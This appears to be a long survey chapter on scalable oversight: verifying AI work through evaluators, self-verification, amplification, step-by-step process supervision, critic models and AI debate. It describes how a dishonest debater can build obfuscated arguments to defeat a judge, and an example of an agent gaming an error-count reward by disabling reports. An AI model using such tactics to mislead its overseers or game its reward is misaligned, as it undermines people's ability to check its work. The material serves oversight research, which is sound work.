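To test whether the evaluator's marks help to train a better model, the team used an evaluator of this kind to choose training examples for Qwen 3.6 Turbo from 19,050 attempts at building a repository. The table shows the model's final scores, averaged over three runs.

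| Training examples | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All available | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Training on the examples the evaluator selected scored 1.91 points higher than training on a random selection of the same size, but training on every example scored higher still. Most of the improvement came from training on any examples at all. Simple rules had already removed the empty or malformed ones. The evaluator would be most useful to a developer who could not train on everything.

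### Using the same model to produce and to check

A company that already uses the strongest available model can't use a stronger one to check its output. *VeriHarness*, from researchers at Google and the University of Cambridge, tests how well a model can verify its own work. The model receives ten attempts at a task and the source files, but no rubric or reference answer. One copy of the model examines the claims on which the attempts differ, another examines the claims they share, and a third uses both sets of findings to pick the best attempt and correct it.

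In one example, the task is to find a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts give $100 million, based on a draft report, and a third gives $120 million, based on the final report. The version history shows that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is the correct amount. The source also shows that the currency should be euros, but all three attempts give dollars. A majority vote would get both the amount and the currency wrong.

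Such errors were common in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task ten times. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of the 1,692 claims that the study examined, and 34% of those agreed values were wrong. For 74% of the other 775 claims, at least one attempt was right, but the most common value was right for only 47%. Disagreement was therefore often useful, because it showed the verifier which claims to check and the correct value was usually among the answers.

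The 34% includes cases where all ten attempts left out something the task required, which the study counted as agreement on a wrong value. A model judge used the benchmark's rubrics to decide which claims were correct, so the percentages also include some of the judge's errors.

The study tested VeriHarness on five benchmarks of office and programming work. These are the average scores:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
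|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Model reads all ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and corrects it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten, according to the benchmark's grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full method gained 6.2 points over a single attempt with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude, a solid improvement without a stronger model. But when VeriHarness only picked one of the attempts, it achieved less than a third of the gain possible from always picking the best one.

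Model judges graded much of this work, so part of the gain could come from preferences that models share. One of the five benchmarks avoids this problem by recalculating each spreadsheet and comparing its cells with a reference version. VeriHarness gained 4.9 points there with Gemini and 4.2 with Claude, which suggests that most of the overall improvement is real.

Picking an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and the version with corrections cost about three times as much. Producing the attempts cost more. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for each set of ten.

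Errors shared by all the attempts remained the hardest to fix. On APEX-Agents, picking one of ten attempts raised Claude's score by 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed, but by only 0.6 when they gave the same answer. The model looking for shared errors never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it failed to reject many that were wrong. In about 70% of these cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error was in a later step.

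The verifier did better with guidance on how such work usually goes wrong. It had 18 short guides written by people, with advice such as checking whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. Without them, the average score fell by about two points. The model could also write its own guides after seeing which of its corrected answers the graders had failed. On new APEX-Agents tasks, these raised the score by 11 points compared with having no guides. On two benchmarks, the model separately arrived at the rule that a recalculation should not count as confirmation just because it matches the ten attempts. However, to learn such rules it needed practice tasks for which someone had already provided a way to grade answers.

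## Checking a long project step by step

VeriHarness missed many shared errors because they were in steps it had not checked. The obvious remedy is to check every step. If a project can be split into steps small enough for somebody to check, and every step passes, a company could trust the whole project even if nobody understands all of it at once. Researchers call this approach "decomposition".

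Lean's kernel already checks proofs step by step, but it has exact rules for when a conclusion follows from earlier results, and nobody has such rules for market studies.

### Building hard judgments out of easy ones

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method meant to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. It builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones, without a separate reward function.

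*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. A person answers a question with the help of a model *M*, a procedure written as Amp(*M*). Developers then train the model to imitate the answers that the person and the model gave together, and repeat the process with the improved model:

$$M_{k+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_k)$$

A person with ten minutes can't judge alone whether a sales forecast is sound, but they can ask the model whether the price matches the survey and whether the population figure matches the census, and then combine the answers. The next model learns to judge forecasts directly, so a person judging the whole study can ask it about the forecast. If each person asks five questions, an answer after three rounds stands in for the work of 31 people and 125 answers from the original model.

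The method assumes that people can split hard questions well and that the model imitates them accurately, because later rounds build on earlier mistakes. Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviour efficiently, but they showed this only on algorithmic problems, which are easier to split than most office work.

### What happened when people tried it

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the first assumption with people. It used the term "factored cognition" for splitting the thinking behind a difficult question into small pieces and giving them to individuals who don't know the big picture (Ought, 2018).

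*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on 40 mathematical programming problems. Each person had ten minutes with a problem before passing their notes and code to somebody who hadn't seen it. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four of the 40.

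The longest relay had 41 players, and its final program still had a one-line bug. The bug was difficult to find in ten minutes because both the problem and the code were complicated. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans don't conclude much from the low success rate, since the players were new to the method and there was no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

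The relay mainly tested whether people could produce work in pieces, while a later experiment by Ought (2020) tested whether they could check it that way. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims, each supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The argument passed only if the judges' combined estimate for every step was high enough.

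Without seeing an argument, the judges did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which averaged about four steps, they accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Two other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. This is weak evidence that the method works, even on one-page reviews.

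Judges sometimes accepted a false claim after overlooking a gap in the argument for it. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the review emphasized the film's politics, that it described a politically charged reception, and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected the excitement to the politics. Judges missed this, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quotation from the review would show it. With a middling choice of settings, nine false claims passed, and overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of them.

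Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. A reader of the whole review could tell they were immature adults, partly because one had graduated from college, but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

AI developers use a similar idea in training. Process supervision rewards the steps of a piece of work, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. To reward steps, developers need labels for them, and they can get these in several ways.

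People can read a solution and mark each step as right or wrong. This is the most direct method, but it needs experts who can follow the work and spend many hours on each long project.

A program can also estimate a step's value by sampling continuations. It returns to the point just after the step, has the model finish the task *k* times, and counts how many attempts succeed:

$$\hat V(h_t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i$$

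Here $h_t$ is the work up to step *t*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the *i*th continuation passes the final check and 0 otherwise. If six of eight continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.75. No person has to label the steps, but the score estimates the model's chance of success from that point, not whether the step is correct. It can be high for a wrong step that the model usually repairs and low for a good step that it usually fails to build on.

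The third option is to have a model judge read each step. This is often the cheapest, but the labels inherit the judge's mistakes.

Developers can train a process reward model on any of these labels to score the steps of new solutions. They can use the scores to reward individual steps during training, to decide which unfinished solutions to continue, or to choose among finished ones. The last use requires combining each solution's step scores into one. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, multiplying them estimates the chance that the whole solution is correct. This penalizes longer solutions, because every extra step lowers the product. Using the lowest step score avoids the penalty, but ignores the greater chance of an error in a longer solution.

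In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early success for this approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained one reward model on human labels for the steps of mathematical solutions and another on final answers. The model trained on step labels was better at picking correct solutions from many attempts. Mathematics suits the method because a competent reader can often judge a line from the lines above it. The solutions were also short compared with a project that takes days.

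### Why long agent runs are harder to score

Yao and colleagues consider sampled continuations impractical for long-running agents. The cost grows quickly, because a longer run has more steps to score and each continuation takes longer to finish. If a run has *T* steps and the continuations finish at the same point as the original, scoring every step before the last takes

$$k\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

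additional steps. With eight continuations per step, a 60-step run needs 14,160 of them, or 236 times the work of the original run. A 200-step run needs 159,200. Eight continuations are also too few for a precise estimate, since a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Each continuation also needs its own copy of the files and programs as they were at that step, as well as a final check to show whether it succeeded. A company can't sample eight futures from page 40 of a market study and see which ones lead to profit.

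An alternative that takes fewer resources is to train a model on past runs to predict whether an unfinished one will succeed. Yao and colleagues tested such a model, the OpenHands Critic, by having it choose among eight attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. It chose a successful attempt 58–60% of the time with one coding agent and 63–65% with another, depending on how much of each attempt it was given. Random choice succeeded 59% and 65% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspect the critic did poorly because these agents behaved differently from the ones in its training data.

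Their own method, Contextual Early Reward, writes a new rubric for each task and stage. It works in four steps:

1. The agent starts several attempts and pauses after a fixed number of actions.
2. A model looks up lessons from similar tasks, especially cases where earlier rubrics had ranked attempts wrongly.
3. It writes criteria that distinguish the current attempts, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing the code, and scores each attempt with evidence from its trace.
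4. The agent continues the most promising attempts and drops those whose scores have fallen.

With Nemotron 3 Ultra as the agent, the attempt chosen by the early method passed the tests 67.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the best rival method, which read finished attempts. The early method also used 65% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). With Qwen 3.6 27B, the pass rates were 71.4% and 69.4%, and the early method used only about 7% fewer tokens. With both models, it achieved about half the gain possible from always picking a successful attempt when there was one.

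Early scores are informative partly because agents seldom recover from a bad start. Yao and colleagues observed that an agent that got stuck might open more files, but it rarely gave up a wrong theory of what caused the bug.

They also used early scores as the reward in training. A small Qwen model trained on only the first 40 steps of each attempt solved 51.6% of the test problems, up from 44.5% before training. The same model trained on complete attempts and real test results reached 49.7%. Early scoring used about half as many tokens during training, partly because it could distinguish between attempts that had the same test result. Training on complete attempts discarded 34% of the groups of attempts because every attempt in the group passed or every one failed, while early scoring discarded 10%. The two-point advantage is small, and the reported margins of error don't cover variation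 between training runs.

Training improved even though the early scores agreed with the final tests on only about 61% of pairs. Some disagreements may reflect good work that the agent later spoiled, but this level of agreement is far too low for deciding whether to trust a particular program. The method also relied on final tests from the start, because a stronger model wrote the training rubrics by comparing earlier attempts that passed with ones that failed. Early prediction can make a good final check more useful, but it can't make up for the lack of one.

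Some long tasks produce measurable results along the way. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes an agent that trains partly on machine-learning competitions. The developers split its work into segments that each end with an experiment, and reward each segment according to how good the result is and how much it improved. They don't need to judge each edit, but a useless edit gets the same credit as a useful one in the same segment.

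### What a long chain of checks can guarantee

If each step of a 200-step project has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole project has only a 13% chance of being flawless. To raise that chance to 95%, each step would have to be right 99.97% of the time. Checking helps a great deal if somebody repairs the errors it finds. The table shows the chance of a flawless result when checks catch different shares of the faulty steps, assuming every repair succeeds.

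| Faulty steps caught | Errors remaining per step | Chance that all 200 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 98% |

False alarms accumulate too. A verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of good steps will raise about four false alarms in a 200-step project, compared with about two real faults. That is tolerable if each alarm takes ten minutes to deal with. But if the company discards any project with a rejected step, it will discard about 98% of the projects that have no faults.

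EleutherAI, a research group, found that splitting a task into steps can improve accuracy, but errors still build up. It had GPT-3, now long obsolete, work out nested arithmetic expressions one operation at a time. Accuracy was 66% with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When the model had to answer in one go, accuracy was 15%, 4% and 2%.

Not every split multiplies errors in this way. *Sage-A1.5* distinguishes agents that build complementary parts of one result from agents that explore different answers to the same question. Complementary parts all have to be right and fit together. When agents explore different answers, one right answer is enough if a verifier can recognize it. For example, if three agents each independently have a 60% chance of finding the answer, at least one will find it 94% of the time.

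### Faults that no single step contains

The table assumes that a project is sound whenever all its steps are, which requires three things:

- **The split is right.** If every part is correct, the conclusion must follow. The argument about the film banned in China failed here, because true supporting claims did not add up to the main claim.
- **Each step makes sense by itself.** The judge must be able to reach the right verdict from the step and a small amount of context. The quotations about "kids" and "brats" were misleading without the rest of the review.
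- **No errors lie between steps.** A revenue forecast that assumes twenty shops and a budget that assumes five can each be reasonable, but they can't both belong in the same plan. Finding the conflict requires comparing them.

Suppose a market-entry study surveys 1,200 households about a $40 monthly subscription, and 360 say they would buy it. The study applies this 30% rate to the country's two million households and forecasts 600,000 customers. It gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, which is correct for a random sample of this size. Separate reviewers check the survey count, the household figure against the census, the multiplication and the margin of error, and they find no errors in any step.

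But the survey company recruited the households from a list of people who already owned a similar product. The study reports this accurately in an appendix, so the reviewer of that page passes it as well. If only a tenth of all households own such a product, and only 2% of the others would subscribe, the real share is 4.8%:

$$0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 4.8\%$$

That means 96,000 customers, less than a sixth of the forecast. No local check finds the fault, because the calculation and the description of the sample are both correct. Checking each claim against its source, as SAURON does, would confirm both.

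The company could add a step to check whether the sample represents the households in the forecast, and a reviewer would then probably find the problem in minutes. But somebody has to know to include that step, and to include one for every other assumption that connects the evidence to the recommendation. Experienced researchers know many of the common assumptions, so a standard list would help, although it would be least useful for an unfamiliar market.

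If one project in ten has a fault of this kind, checking every step perfectly can't make more than 90% of projects sound. Spot checks on randomly chosen steps have the same limit, since those steps come from the same list.

Checking a project step by step also requires a record of the steps, which many automated research systems don't release. Ding and colleagues contrast them with the Robot Scientist, a yeast-genetics system from two decades ago that logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. A reviewer could trace its claims through those logs.

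### Rewarding steps or results

Process supervision limits an agent to work the judge can follow. If the judge rewards only steps that look sensible, the agent has little reason to try a strange approach that would work. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture looked like a miracle even to Tao, so a judge scoring the steps towards it might have discouraged them. Routine algebra confirmed the result, so nobody needed to approve those steps.

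Results can also reveal faults that a judge would miss on paper. For example, running a program often exposes errors that an experienced programmer overlooked while reading it. But outcome supervision rewards whatever produced the result. If a developer rewards an agent for few error reports in the first hour after release, the agent can score well by preventing errors or by switching off the reports. The error count alone can't distinguish the two, but someone who reads the changes might notice the difference.

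*Sage-A1.5* combines the two methods with a weight for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_{\text{proc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}$$

The first term trains the model on results. The second compares its choices, token by token, with those of a specialist teacher model. The developers weight the two terms for each example according to what feedback is available and how many resources it takes to get. They use results alone where these are easy to check, and can use the teacher alone for work such as machine-learning engineering, where final results take a lot of resources to obtain. They can use both for many instruction-following examples. The teacher's feedback arrives sooner than the final result, but it measures only how closely the model matches the teacher, so the model can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

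A company can divide the checks on a market study in much the same way. It can test the financial model by comparing its output with past sales, without anyone having to approve each formula. But it would have to launch the product to see how well the survey sample was chosen, so somebody has to judge that choice in advance.

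## Debate and critique as help for a weaker judge

The reviewers of the market-entry study missed the biased survey sample because nobody had asked them to compare the appendix with the forecast. Another model could point it out to them. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a critique, which is a list of specific problems in the work, and a person decides which are real. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that this should help because confirming a bug is much easier than finding it.

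### Models that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea with short summaries. People received a summary of one aspect of a story or article and listed every flaw they could find. Those who also saw eight critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws than those without help and took only slightly longer.

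People may accept false criticisms, so a longer list of problems doesn't prove that a review is better. The researchers therefore had writers deliberately hide a flaw in some summaries. Reviewers who saw critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. The writers judged a similar share of the listed problems valid in both groups (71% with critiques, 73% without). Even with critiques, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws, on a task that took people about ten minutes.

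The study also found signs that a model can detect flaws it doesn't state. The researchers had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of picking the better one. In one, the model rated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged how serious the problem was. Picking by the model's rating gave better summaries, and larger models did not close the gap. The model may have detected problems that its critiques left out, but its rating may also have reflected something irrelevant, such as a careless author's writing style. On two other tasks, adding numbers and answering reading questions, critiques worked better than ratings. A company that uses a critic model should probably ask for a rating too, since an answer rated as likely flawed is worth checking further even when the critique names no flaw.

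McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write the kind they rated highly. The inserted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Without them, raters agreed less often about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were worse.

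CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't always know the software libraries the code used.

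The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training. People who edited the model's critique found more bugs than people working alone and reported fewer false ones than the model alone.

A critic can be worth using even though its false alarms take time to dismiss. Suppose it lists 40 problems in a 200-part project, eight of them are real, and each of the 40 takes ten minutes to check. The reviewer finds the eight faults in under seven hours, while the local checks in the earlier example took nearly seventeen. The time saved is worthwhile unless the critic missed the worst fault.

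OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a second person reviewed the answer with its critique, that person substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second person reviewed answers without critiques. Some of the difference arises because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a convincing critique may also have led some reviewers to lower the rating.

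Both studies used models that are now obsolete, so their exact figures matter less than their limitations. The code was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines or files. Planted flaws also differ from natural ones. When Leike recommended planting flaws as a general test of such methods, an audience member pointed out that evaluators might detect the editing instead of the flaw.

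A critique can also be too hard for a person to check. Leike gives the example of a bug that can be demonstrated only with a complicated test, which may contain a bug of its own. The reviewer then needs help checking the critique as well as the code. One solution is to have another model respond to the critique.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for two models. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train the models by having them play each other many times. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

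Suppose the judge is a manager with fifteen minutes, and the question is whether the market-entry study's forecast of 600,000 customers is sound. The defender says it is, and the challenger says it is far too high because the 30% subscription rate doesn't apply to most households. The defender replies that the rate comes from a random sample of 1,200 households, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. The challenger accepts the arithmetic but claims that everyone in the sample already owned a similar product. The defender denies this, so the challenger quotes one sentence from page 74, in the appendix. The manager opens page 74, finds the sentence and rules for the challenger.

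The manager has read only one line of an eighty-page study. The two models found that line because each had to answer the other's last point, and the exchange stopped when they disagreed about something the manager could look up. If the defender had admitted where the sample came from and argued that the households in it were typical, the debate would have moved to that claim.

The rules are stricter than those of an ordinary discussion. A model that switches to a new argument loses, and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, however good the others are. This keeps debates short, because the judge doesn't have to hear every consideration. Irving and colleagues worry that people may find these rules unnatural, since a judge who hears a debater make one moving argument and one false one may still believe the moving one.

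The judge doesn't always need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one model claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The models argue until they disagree about a single inference, such as whether something defined by two unique things is itself unique. A judge might be able to follow that without knowing what the things are. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether people can do this reliably.

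### What perfect players could achieve

A claim that a study contains an error has a short certificate, but a claim that it contains none usually doesn't. Debate offers a substitute. In a debate with one statement and one reply, the defender can win if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Here *q* is the question, *x* is the defender's statement, *y* is the challenger's reply, and *H* is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the defender wins. The formula means that the defender has a statement that wins against every possible reply. The judge can't consider every reply, but a perfect challenger would find a winning reply if one existed, so the challenger's failure shows that there is none.

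Longer debates can settle harder questions. If both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the result with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a model gives a count of the primes up to a billion. The judge then asks for the count up to half a billion, and subtracting it from the total gives the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent identifies one that is. The model then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds, the dispute concerns one number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

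The argument depends on the opponent always being able to tell which half is wrong. A perfect player could, but a real model may detect that the total is false without being able to locate the error.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how they changed the rules to stop several tricks. For example, a debater who makes an ambiguous claim has to answer questions about it before learning which part of the argument will be attacked. But a dishonest debater could still build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

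Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by picking some number *X* and claiming that RSA-2048 has no factors below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an honest opponent could reliably say which only if they could factor the number.

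Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the test for primes is much simpler than factoring. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater could pick a helpful claim that was about as likely to be true as false, argue for it, and repeat. Eventually the argument contained enough false claims to support almost any conclusion, and the opponent had no easy way to find them.

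Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the false one is 2%. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of the same length, and the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart.

This is a serious objection for long projects, because experts often know things for reasons they can't easily explain. An analyst who has seen many similar forecasts may recognise within ten minutes that one is too optimistic. A full argument that a newcomer could check might take hundreds of steps, and the analyst might not notice a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They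 believe many important decisions don't have such arguments.

### Changing the rules to remove the advantage

In one reply, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the defender writes out the complete argument, the challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest model can win with about as much work as solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

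Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of opinion. The defender therefore predicts how people would vote, for instance that three-quarters of them would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the challenger disputes this, a group of people vote on that study, and the defender wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

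This requires three things that a market study may not have:

- People must be able to verify the whole argument, given enough time, and the defender must be able to write it out.
- Both models must predict human judgments accurately.
- Small errors in those judgments must not add up to a different conclusion.

The number of judgments can also be large, even though it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgments, assuming the conclusion shifts no more than the judgments beneath it. The theorem describes how the work grows, and a practical version would have to use far fewer judgments.

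*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could check is too long for the model to write out in full. In that case, developers have to go back to debates that explore only part of the argument, where obfuscation is a problem again.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the mistake. A prover model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator model only gives each of these a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

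In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can assign each of the two claims about the factors a probability of 50%. To win, the prover has to show whether one of these probabilities is too high or too low, which requires some information about where the factors are. If neither model has this information, the estimator wins. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average while using about as much computation as the prover.

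The disadvantage is that some correct arguments lose too. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 claims to be true, and all of them are. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 99%, and the claims are treated as independent, the conclusion gets a probability of only 37%. The prover would have to show that the 99% probabilities should have been 100%, which is very hard when people's judgments are imprecise. The honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change a little. An argument that needs any six of ten independent pieces of evidence is much more stable. If each piece has a 90% chance of holding up, the conclusion is more than 99% likely.

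Like the strategy of sending unclear work back, this accepts more false negatives to get fewer false positives. It protects the company from a bad study that nobody can refute, but it doesn't show that a good study can be written in a stable form. In an earlier version of the theory, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and repaired the error before joining as co-authors.

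*How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, explores ways to do without the opponent. Classic results show that a weak verifier can check a much stronger prover by questioning it, but they require an exact mathematical definition of the task and can fail when the work depends on human judgment. The paper extends some of these single-prover methods to computations that consult an outside source of judgments. All these results show what is possible under the rules with suitable players, but not whether training would produce such players.

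### What experiments have found

In the earliest test, Irving and colleagues showed two programs a picture of a handwritten digit and had them take turns revealing single pixels to a small image classifier. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right far more often than when it saw the same number of random pixels. But the experiment did not compare debate with a single helper choosing informative pixels, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

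Later experiments used short science-fiction stories that the debaters could read in full, while the judge could read them only briefly or not at all. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges limited time with the story and found that debate didn't help them. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists Michael and colleagues' explanations for the difference: their judges could ask questions, decided when the debate ended, and couldn't read the story at all. The same paper found that judges became more accurate when the debating models had trained against copies of themselves.

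McAleese and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges of these stories were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because more persuasive models might have been better at misleading people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count that study and a 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues among the positive signs for debate on standard question sets.

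In all the story experiments, the judge mainly lacked information. Someone who had read the story could often have answered the question without help, and a good quotation could be enough to answer it. A manager who hasn't read the appendix is in the same position. The experiments provide little evidence about judges who lack ability, such as a manager who has read the appendix but doesn't understand why the sample matters.

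*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) comes closer to testing ability. It used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. In five experiments with 507 people, debate helped the human judges, especially the less confident ones. Results for model judges were mixed. The table shows two of them alongside the digit experiment.

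| Judge | Task | What the judge mainly lacked | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | Recognise a digit from 4 pixels | Information | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Small image classifier | Recognise a digit from 6 pixels | Information | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Scientific discoveries | Expertise | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Scientific discoveries | Expertise | 85.3% | 79.0% |

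Neither result for language models is strong evidence. If debate had no effect, a difference as large as GPT-5.2's would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers ran more than forty experiments with models. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is slightly more likely to be due to chance. The human results are better evidence that debate can help a judge who lacks expertise, although ten topics are too few to show how widely this applies.

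For training, it is more useful to know whether debate helps a weak judge produce better labels than other methods do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with judging the answer alone and with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. It concludes that debate helps when a stronger model wrote the answer.

How much stronger the other model is also matters. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own work improved faster. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the gap more directly in four games, including debate and a game of hiding back doors in code, and measured each side's strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for the same gap, supervision succeeded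 most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

A debate that works with today's models may fail with a much stronger pair of debaters. Matching the debaters in strength keeps one from overpowering the other, but it doesn't make the judge stronger.

### Disputes that come down to one line

Many disputes in a long project end in a question that a judge can settle by looking something up or running something. In research, these questions include whether a program was trained on its own test data, whether a cited trial measured exam results, and whether an analysis left out failed runs. In a business study, they include whether a revenue figure came from a draft report and whether a survey reached the right households. Software also has many such disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe one about a large code change that ends with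 the question of which version of a library the company is running.

Even when a conclusion rests on many considerations, a debate can narrow to one claim for the judge to check. If the defender estimates a market by summing twelve regions, the challenger can dispute one region, then one city, then the source for that city. Irving and colleagues point out that this works well when a simple operation such as addition combines the evidence, but they are unsure whether it works in general. When the evidence consists of many weak signs, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each, so that a weak point loses the debate only if a debater has overstated it. They expect people to find such debates hard to judge.

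Even the dispute about the survey leaves the manager unsure what the forecast should be. The line on page 74 shows that the forecast of 600,000 customers is unsound, but the corrected figure of 96,000 assumed that 2% of the other households would subscribe, and nothing in the study supports or refutes that number. An honest debater should say so. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a model for admitting ignorance if it can defend the admission, though debate would be useless if admitting ignorance were always the best move.

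The recommendation to enter the market is harder still. It may depend on the forecast, a competitor's likely response, the value of arriving early and how much money the company can afford to lose. The judge can't just add these factors together, because arriving early is valuable if competitors stay away but may be a mistake if it starts a price war. Two honest debaters could agree on every line in the study and still disagree about whether the company should enter.

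## How selection and training exploit a verifier's errors

Every verifier described so far makes mistakes, including a judge who has heard a good debate. The harm from these mistakes depends on how much of the work is good to begin with and on whether the generator has learned what the verifier gets wrong.

### Accepted work when good work is rare

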